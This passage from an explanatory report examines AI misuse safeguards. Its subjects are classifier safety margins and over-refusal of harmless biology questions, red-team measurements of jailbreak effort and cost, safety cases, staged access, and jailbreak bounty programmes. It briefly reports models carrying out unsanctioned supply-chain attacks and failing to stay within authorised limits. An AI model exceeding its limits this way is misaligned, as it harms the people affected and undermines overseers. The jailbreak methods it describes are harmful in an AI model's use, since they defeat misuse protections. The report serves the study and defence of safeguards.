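Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from a different test with a different classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Software work makes up a large share of what people ask AI models for, while weapons questions are a small share, and much software work resembles hacking. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

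| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
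| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing repairs, investigating a break-in | Allow, though some blocks occur by mistake |

The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. It covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and a little of the benign one. If the classifier blocked only clearly harmful requests, a small error could let a harmful one through. With the margin, the classifier can rate a harmful request as somewhat safer than it is and still block it.

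According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin for error much larger than in any earlier launch because it expected determined attackers and wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers. It also made wrongly blocked requests less disruptive. On most of its services, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that trigger the classifiers, and Anthropic notifies the user.

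Jailbreaks differ in how far past the blocking point they work. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifier should have blocked, but that lies within the margin or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it. Narrow and universal jailbreaks get answers to dangerous requests beyond the margin, either for a single request or for a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 was minor, including one from Amazon researchers that led it to add another classifier. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it depends partly on treating the discovery of a flaw as low risk if weaker models can find it too.

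A wide margin helps most when a harmful request looks slightly more innocent than it is. It helps much less against a good disguise, which can make a harmful request look ordinary enough to pass any margin that still allows ordinary requests. A classifier with more information is a better defence against such disguises. Cunningham and colleagues found that reading requests and answers together more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks and also reduced wrong refusals, which widening a margin always increases.

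### The price of each extra catch

Catching a few more harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A looser setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. A stricter one catches 99% and wrongly blocks 2%, so each day it stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones.

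| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 | about 50,000 | about 1 in 530 |
| Stricter | 1 | about 200,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The stricter setting catches four more harmful requests a day but refuses about 150,000 more harmless ones, or 37,500 for each extra harmful request caught. It is worthwhile if missing a harmful request does more than 37,500 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. If each wrong refusal costs the user 10 cents in lost time, catching one more harmful request costs $3,750, which is cheap if that request would have led to a serious break-in. If each wrong refusal delays a professional and costs $5, catching one more costs $187,500.

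The right setting also depends on how common attacks are. With 10,000 harmful requests a day instead of 100, the stricter setting would catch 400 more of them, with only about 375 wrong refusals for each extra catch. A developer cannot easily measure how many harmful requests it receives, because it does not see the ones it misses.

Attackers can try again, so the difference between blocking 95% and 99% of attempts is larger than it looks. If every attempt had an independent chance of slipping through, an attacker would need about 14 attempts for an even chance of success against the looser setting and about 69 against the stricter one. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure. But each failure also alerts the people monitoring accounts, and the stricter setting gives them more alerts before the attacker succeeds. Since more than 99% of blocked requests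 are harmless under either setting, they cannot act on one block alone and need to look for accounts with a pattern of blocks.

### Who pays for the margin

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's guardrails triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, still called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

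Refusals also vary widely by subject, which an average doesn't show. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that when an anonymous tester put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to the model in June, it blocked 43. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

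The test was small, and the 36% overall rate means little because the tester chose many questions close to biology. But 15 out of 15 is strong evidence that the classifier blocked most questions of that kind. Anthropic later confirmed the general finding, saying it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The clean result in computer security offers limited reassurance because the exam questions tested knowledge and did not ask the model to work on code, which is where a software defender would run into the guardrails.

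Fable 5's guardrails hinder security professionals most where the model would be most useful to them. The guardrails were meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so defenders without special access could not use Fable 5 to find those flaws before a well-resourced attacker, who may find them by other means. The guardrails also block people hired to test a client's defences.

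Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse could have been catastrophic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the company on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that users who disliked being sent back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had Opus all of the time.

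That argument is sound for most users, since Fable 5 gave them something new and took nothing away. It is much weaker for biologists, because a model that refuses nearly all biology offers them little beyond what Opus does. The argument also justifies a wide margin only while the developer is working to narrow it.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin for error by rewriting the biology classifier's rules with advice from specialists, describing harmless uses in detail and retraining the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

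In September the company made a similar change in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches its users. Defenders usually have the source code of the systems they protect and attackers often do not, so this rule separates the two groups better than a ban on all advanced flaw-finding would. According to Anthropic's measurements, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5. The company kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking than Opus 5.

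## Testing the guardrails and choosing who gets access

A developer can count how many harmless requests its classifiers block, but it has to let people attack the classifiers to learn how well they resist. The result depends on who the attackers are, how much time they have and what the developer counts as a successful attack. A developer that settles these points in advance can use the result to decide who should get the model.

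### Planning a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025). First, the developer states what its guardrails must achieve and against which attackers. Second, it lists the guardrails it plans to use, including those that control who can open an account and those that keep the rest working over time. Third, it gathers evidence that they are strong enough, and asks outsiders to collect some of that evidence or check it. Fourth, it schedules repeat tests, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule justify its claim that the guardrails are strong enough, and writes down its reasons so that others can criticise them.

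A safety claim has to be specific enough for a test to refute it. Almost any test result is compatible with "our model is safe from misuse", but a test could refute the claim that someone with no biology training would need at least 200 hours to get usable help with a weapon. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) also argue that researchers should test against clear product specifications and realistic attackers, and should test whole systems as well as models. Testers who attack only the model learn nothing about the classifiers around it, and attacking the classifiers alone won't reveal the risk from stolen accounts.

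Giving testers freedom to adapt can change which model looks safest. Cisco's researchers tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations in which they kept trying after a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in longer conversations. The rate for Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in the longer conversations, about 8%.

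The Nova result is odd because an attacker allowed several turns can always stop after one. The two tests probably also differed in their questions or methods. Cisco sells security products, which gives it a reason to publicise weaknesses. Its results still show that a developer cannot assume a ranking based on single prompts will hold against persistent attackers.

Testers also define a successful jailbreak differently. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks that reliably extract answers almost as accurate as an unguarded model's. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, required success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. Counts made under different definitions are not directly comparable.

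Before the test begins, the developer should decide when it will stop. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge, every complete break came in the last two days, so Anthropic would have recorded none if it had stopped after five. Stopping at the first break also loses information, because one break does not show how many other weaknesses remain.

In a November 2026 case study, the AI Security Institute found that how evaluators select attacks can make their tests of monitoring systems misleading.

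### How many hours a break takes

The AI Security Institute often measures guardrails by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the older model's guardrails in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the newer model's guardrails took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which worked on 89% of the requests. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

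If each time comes from a single search, luck could account for much of the 40-fold difference. Assuming an expert's chance of success in any given minute stays the same throughout the search, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The change in method is better evidence of progress, since the expert could copy a public attack for the older model but had to invent one for the newer model.

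Seven hours is still less than a long working day. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with people who could never have found it themselves, so the time the first expert needs may be a poor guide to how long later attackers need.

The Institute's other comparisons all concern recent models, and they vary nearly as much:

| What differs | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
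| Developer (both for biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes if anyone can download the model | 5 hours if the developer hosts it |

A developer therefore cannot use a good result in biology as evidence that its cybersecurity guardrails work, or assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences.

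In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the Institute's red-team lead, called time to break "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the tester's skill and prior knowledge of the system. Davies also said his team had found more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, so a figure of seven hours may fall as attackers learn.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose, against four leading models. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

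To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests in a subject. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in that subject and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 hand-picked attempts | Average spend per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding and confirming one |
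|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found | above $14,200 |

The costs in the table come from the random search. The last column gives the range across subjects, leaving out biology for Grok and Gemini because the search found no universal jailbreak there.

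The two cost columns measure different things. The researchers got $58 by dividing their spending on Grok by the 63 jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to check that it works reliably. Many of the 63 may also be slight variations on the same idea. The last column accounts for both, and gives a higher cost.

The choice of method can reverse the order of the subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, names cybersecurity as Grok's weakest subject, at $24 per jailbreak. By the other method, it is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable subjects, at $206. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, so Grok was cheap to break by both methods. However, both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the cost of building it.

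Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, since Timm and colleagues checked that answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would give a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offered nothing beyond existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

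However, this objection does not explain the gap between the models, because the researchers used the same requests and the same definition of success for all four. Of the 500 hand-picked attacks, 46% worked as universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none did on Fable 5 or Sol. Gemini's guardrails were clearly weaker against these attacks, though the test cannot show how much harm that weakness makes possible.

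### What "none found" means

The 3/*n* rule for harmless test conversations also applies to failed attacks. If each random combination has the same chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, finding none in 1,000 attempts gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 0.3%, the value at which (1 − *p*)^1000 equals 5%. If *p* were 0.3%, another 1,000 random attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one universal jailbreak.

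The 0.3% bound does not rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks, although there may also be none. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The researchers based their $14,200 estimate of the cost of a search on the same 0.3% rate, the highest compatible with their results. At that rate, a random search takes about 333 attempts on average.

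That cost is a lower limit only for an attacker who searches the way FAR.AI did. On the weaker models, picking attacks by hand raised the share of successful attempts from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The 500 failed hand-picked attacks against Fable 5 and Sol are therefore stronger evidence than the 1,000 failed random ones. But one person chose all the hand-picked attacks, and someone with different experience might have chosen better.

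The scoring may also have hidden some successes. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human judges identified. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 80% of requests would have appeared to work on about 61%, too few to count as universal. The human check included no successful jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the graders' miss rate on those models is unknown.

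The bound also does not cover untested methods. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses because they cost much more to run, but noted that these can work particularly well against the best-defended models. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against such models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found none for that model.

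Later tests had similar results. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

A result of "none found" is still useful because it shows that someone with public methods and a few hundred dollars would probably fail, which was not true of Grok or Gemini. A developer should report it with the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the methods they did not try.

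### From effort to risk

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on how much effort real attackers would put in and on what they could do without it, so a developer can't judge this from the seven-hour or $14,200 figure alone.

Engineers in other industries make this kind of judgment in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that safeguards keep people from using that ability. OpenAI had measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and found it Critical, so only the second argument was available for that model.

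*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for a hypothetical developer. It considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer these requests, and the developer records how many each red-teamer has succeeded with after each hour.

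Tests of the guardrails should favour the testers, so that the estimate is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. The developer hires people more skilled than the expected attackers, pays them well for success and gives them at least as much information about the guardrails. It lets testers continue after suspicious behaviour, since a ban would interrupt the test, and adds the time a real attacker would lose to one. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the account checks.

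The developer then converts time into risk. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly harm as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the model's uplift, expressed as expected yearly harm.

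The formula represents guardrails as a delay. If someone could reach a given chance of success in *t* days with an unguarded model, they need *t* + *E* days with a guarded one, where *E* is the time they spend getting past the guardrails. Some people give up because the project would take too long.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Twenty people a year start an attempt, and those who finish have a 10% chance of success. Finishing takes 120 days without the model and 60 days with an unguarded version. The project involves 300 requests to the model, and the red team needs an hour to get each one past the guardrails, which adds about 38 working days.

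| Situation | Days needed | Share willing to spend that long | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 15% | 0.3 | none |
| Model without guardrails | 60 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Guarded model | 98 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Guarded model, universal jailbreak in circulation | about 60 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The guardrails prevent most of the added harm as long as every request takes the attacker an hour. Once a universal jailbreak is circulating, attackers no longer need that hour, and the risk returns to what it would be without guardrails. The Institute's seven-hour figure is the time to find a universal jailbreak, so a developer cannot multiply it by 300 requests. The developer has to consider how soon someone will find one and how widely it will spread.

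Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the estimate with three rules. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a limit set in advance. It keeps testing after release, and lets its red team look for jailbreaks that other people have published or are selling. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the guardrails or restricts access within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was enough time to respond.

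That margin exists because the imagined attacker needs months to finish. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably could not react in time if a few requests were enough to cause serious harm, and they leave such cases unresolved. Cyberattacks may be one of them, since an attacker can use a working exploit the same day. The example also covers only novices, whereas a state intelligence service could spend far more than $30,000.

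The paper describes its uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters." Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist, and small changes to those guesses could move an AI model across the limit. Still, a developer must state its guesses to do the calculation, so others can dispute them. The AI Security Institute, whose staff co-wrote the paper, argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that thresholds on measured guardrail strength would make decisions about release and access more transparent.

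### General release, staged access or holding back

A developer can offer a model to everyone, give it first to a few vetted users (staged access), or keep it in-house. Guardrail tests matter most for general release, because many more people will attack the model. With staged access, the developer relies mainly on its choice of users.

Anthropic chose staged access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The main argument was that the model could find flaws and write exploits much faster than software makers could repair the flaws, so a general release would have given attackers the same tool before defenders had finished using it. The AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it. Mozilla's 271 additional fixes in one Firefox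 release show how valuable such a period can be.

Staged access seems to give defenders a head start of only months, which is worth little unless they use it. In December 2025 the Institute, citing outside data, estimated that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That estimate concerns general ability and may not hold for hacking. If it does, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would become freely available between August and December 2026, whatever Anthropic decided. Defenders whom Anthropic did not select benefit only indirectly, such as when Mozilla fixes software they use.

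In June Anthropic split one model into two products, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. An outsider who wanted to use Mythos Preview needed access to an approved account, but an attacker can open an ordinary Fable 5 account and look for a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities. The safety of the public release therefore depended on the classifiers, so FAR.AI's failure to break them became important evidence, subject to the limits described above.

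OpenAI made a similar split for GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out on 3 September, two days after declaring the model Critical in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. In November the company gave a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers.

Vetting users does not help when the danger comes from the model's own actions. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks compromise software that others depend on, and an honest customer could set one off without asking for it.

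That same day the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Neither a stricter classifier for users' requests nor a shorter customer list would have solved that problem. Holding the model back was reasonable, although OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, which outsiders could not fully check.

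### What evidence should widen access

A period without serious incidents among vetted users justifies only a somewhat larger release. If 1,000 users cause none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3% per user, by the same calculation as for jailbreaks. At that upper bound, 10,000 similar users would cause about 30 incidents over a similar period, and a million would cause about 3,000. Expanding access about tenfold at a time limits the damage if the first stage was incident-free only by luck, because each step risks about 30 incidents at the highest rate consistent with the evidence.

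This reasoning fails if the new users differ from the old ones, as they usually do. Anthropic and OpenAI select their first users for being trustworthy, so those users' behaviour is weak evidence of how criminals would use the model. Early use is better evidence about risks that do not depend on bad intentions, such as the model exceeding its instructions. It also shows how useful the model is for defence and which harmless requests the guardrails block.

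To get evidence about hostile users, a developer has to pay people to act like them. Before a general release, expert red-teamers who can adapt their attacks should have tried to break the exact version the public will get, in each dangerous subject. The developer should know how much time an attacker needs for each harmful request, and compare that with the time the model saves. It should also have shown, preferably in a drill, that it can fix a universal jailbreak before an attacker could finish using it. That may be impossible for cyberattacks, which take fewer steps than biological attacks. This is a reason to keep the most dangerous cyber functions behind vetting for longer than those in biology.

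Changes outside the company can also justify wider access. A flaw-finding model becomes less dangerous once software makers have fixed the flaws it finds and users have installed the fixes. It also adds less to the risk once attackers can get an equally good tool elsewhere. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish the share of reported flaws that defenders have fixed, so that outsiders could judge whether a restricted release has served its purpose.

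Developers can open one function at a time, as Anthropic did with source-code searches in Fable 5.1. If misuse rises afterwards, the developer knows which change to suspect. Some excluded defenders also get access without waiting until every function is safe to open.

A developer should write down these conditions, and a date for reviewing them, before the restricted release begins. Otherwise commercial pressure may lead it to widen access on weak evidence. A developer may also keep access restricted for too long, because it gets the blame for an attack carried out with its model but rarely for a break-in that a defender without access failed to prevent.

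## Finding jailbreaks after release

A public release exposes a model to far more attackers than any company could hire. Anthropic's public challenge lasted a week, but a released model faces attacks for months. Guardrails also change, as Anthropic's did in August and September 2026, and a change can open a gap that testers of earlier versions could not have found.

Some of the people searching for jailbreaks mean harm. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers that Russian cybercriminals had already used jailbreaks. They also cited reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

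The exposure window is the time from when attackers can first use a jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Its length depends partly on who else finds the jailbreak and how quickly they can reach someone able to fix it.

### Paid bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting or selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic each pay for universal jailbreaks in biology and choose who may take part.

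OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), launched in April, required a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this temporary bounty into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

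Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. The company runs the programme through HackerOne, a firm that manages bug bounties, and gives participants free use of its latest model with the current classifiers. Participants may disclose their membership, but they may not describe any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has fixed.

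| Programme | Who may join | What it covers | Top payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks, mainly in biology | $35,000 | NDA, which continues after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No NDA, but researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |

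The two bounties target the jailbreaks that would help a novice most, and are likely to miss a narrow jailbreak that would be enough for a trained attacker. OpenAI's single-prompt rule also excluded attacks that build up over a long conversation.

The pay may be too low to attract many experts. If a universal jailbreak took about 1,736 hours to find, as the one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's most recent classifier design did, a $35,000 reward would come to about $20 an hour, and $50,000 to about $29. Someone who expects to be much faster than average might still apply. OpenAI pays far more for some other flaws. In November 2026 it raised the top reward in its general bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

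Accepted participants can report jailbreaks directly to the company at any time, but anyone else who comes across one has to apply and wait. Neither company commits in its published rules to replying or fixing a jailbreak by a particular date.

### Open reporting programmes

Anthropic's cyber programme, which began in July 2026, has much looser rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic announced the programme alongside a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, soon after the US government's intervention over Fable 5.

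An open programme can collect narrow jailbreaks and reports from people who would never apply to a private one. Without payment, it probably attracts fewer long searches. Its staff also have to sort through more weak reports. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports in its first year of paying for flaws in its AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. That rate was similar to the one in its other reward programmes, so the sorting is a normal part of asking the public for help.

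Most public bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) started a public safety bounty in March that covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It refers people with jailbreaks to its private campaigns. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. The company promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but its rules do not make clear whether this applies to jailbreaks sent to that address.

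### Why Google does not pay for jailbreaks

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and excluded jailbreaks from it. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company saying that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bugs bounties*, Google still wants people to report jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that those buttons record the context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

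Google gave three further reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so the harm to users is difficult to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

The point about sessions holds for a rude answer but not for help with a weapon, where the victims are other people. The other two difficulties are real, but OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties despite them. Each sets a fixed group of questions so that its staff can check whether a jailbreak works, and Anthropic pays only for new jailbreaks. OpenAI used to exclude jailbreaks because they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to its rules on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform. It now pays $50,000 for one kind. A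 developer also doesn't need to fix every jailbreak for a report to be useful, since some defences can block a whole family of jailbreaks using a few examples.

Google also found many reports hard to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a jailbreak works one time in 100, an employee who tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it work. The most dangerous jailbreaks are the easiest to reproduce, since they are dangerous partly because they work reliably.

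Feedback buttons suit a user reporting one bad answer, but not a researcher with a universal jailbreak, who needs to explain a method that works across many conversations. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they found no way to describe a method, no acknowledgement of a report and no guarantee that anyone would act on it.

### Government testers and independent researchers

Government testers can spend days on a single system and concentrate on the most serious harms. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and ongoing, so it can report its findings to people who know the guardrails. But it has few experts for the number of models on sale, and a jailbreak may be in use for some time before they look for it. Earlier access would help, and Anthropic said it would give designated government partners more early access to future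 models that are significantly more capable, according to Quartz (2026).

Testers who have good contacts with developers may still not get jailbreaks fixed quickly. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release and for governments afterwards. Gleave says that companies listen to its reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, decide alone when to update their guardrails, and do not promise to act.

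Academic researchers tend to find general methods, which are more useful to a developer than one working prompt because they reveal a class of weaknesses. Publication is slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a paper appears, but the method can still work on later models. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly with methods from public sources, which anyone who wanted to misuse those models could also have read.

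Researchers can shorten the delay by warning the developer before they publish. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, does this for universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses but keeps its freedom to publish, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Independent researchers without such a policy also have to worry about losing their accounts and facing legal action, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use.

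### What the developer's own monitoring finds

Attackers leave traces on the developer's servers when they use a hosted model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that was 80–90% automated and run with Anthropic's own models. A bounty hunter could have shown that the model would carry out one of the steps, but only evidence from the attack itself could show that someone had joined the steps together and how much human work this replaced. Developers can also use logs to identify which accounts to close and which victims to warn.

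The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs. Even if it is somewhat too high, testers who work from a list of forbidden questions might never have thought to try such a use. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes another unexpected use, in which malware from late 2025 called general-purpose models while running and had them write its malicious functions.

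Monitoring lets a developer act without waiting for a report, but it finds an attack only if software or staff recognise it. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models leaves each developer with an incomplete and perhaps innocent-looking record, and the evidence may sit in the logs for weeks before anyone connects it.

Bounties can help to measure what monitoring misses, and Anthropic lists a test of its own monitoring among the purposes of its programme. If participants find 20 jailbreaks and the monitoring independently flags 15 of them, the best estimate is that it catches three-quarters of similar attempts, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The share is probably lower for real attackers, such as spies, because they try to hide what they are doing and paid testers have little reason to.

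### Jailbreaks posted in public

People also post jailbreaks on social media, for attention, out of frustration or to make developers fix them quickly. Soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its guardrails. Anthropic replied that his examples did not show a real bypass of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, and the public evidence did not settle the matter.

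A screenshot of a jailbreak can show that a model gave an alarming answer once, but it seldom shows whether the method is reliable or the answer correct. Public posts reach the developer quickly, sometimes faster than a private email, and anyone can write one. But a post that includes a working method reveals the jailbreak to attackers and the developer at the same time.

### The dispute over secrecy

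Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outsiders often have no proper way to report a jailbreak, that companies that offer bounties demand too much secrecy, and that developers grade reports by unpublished rules.

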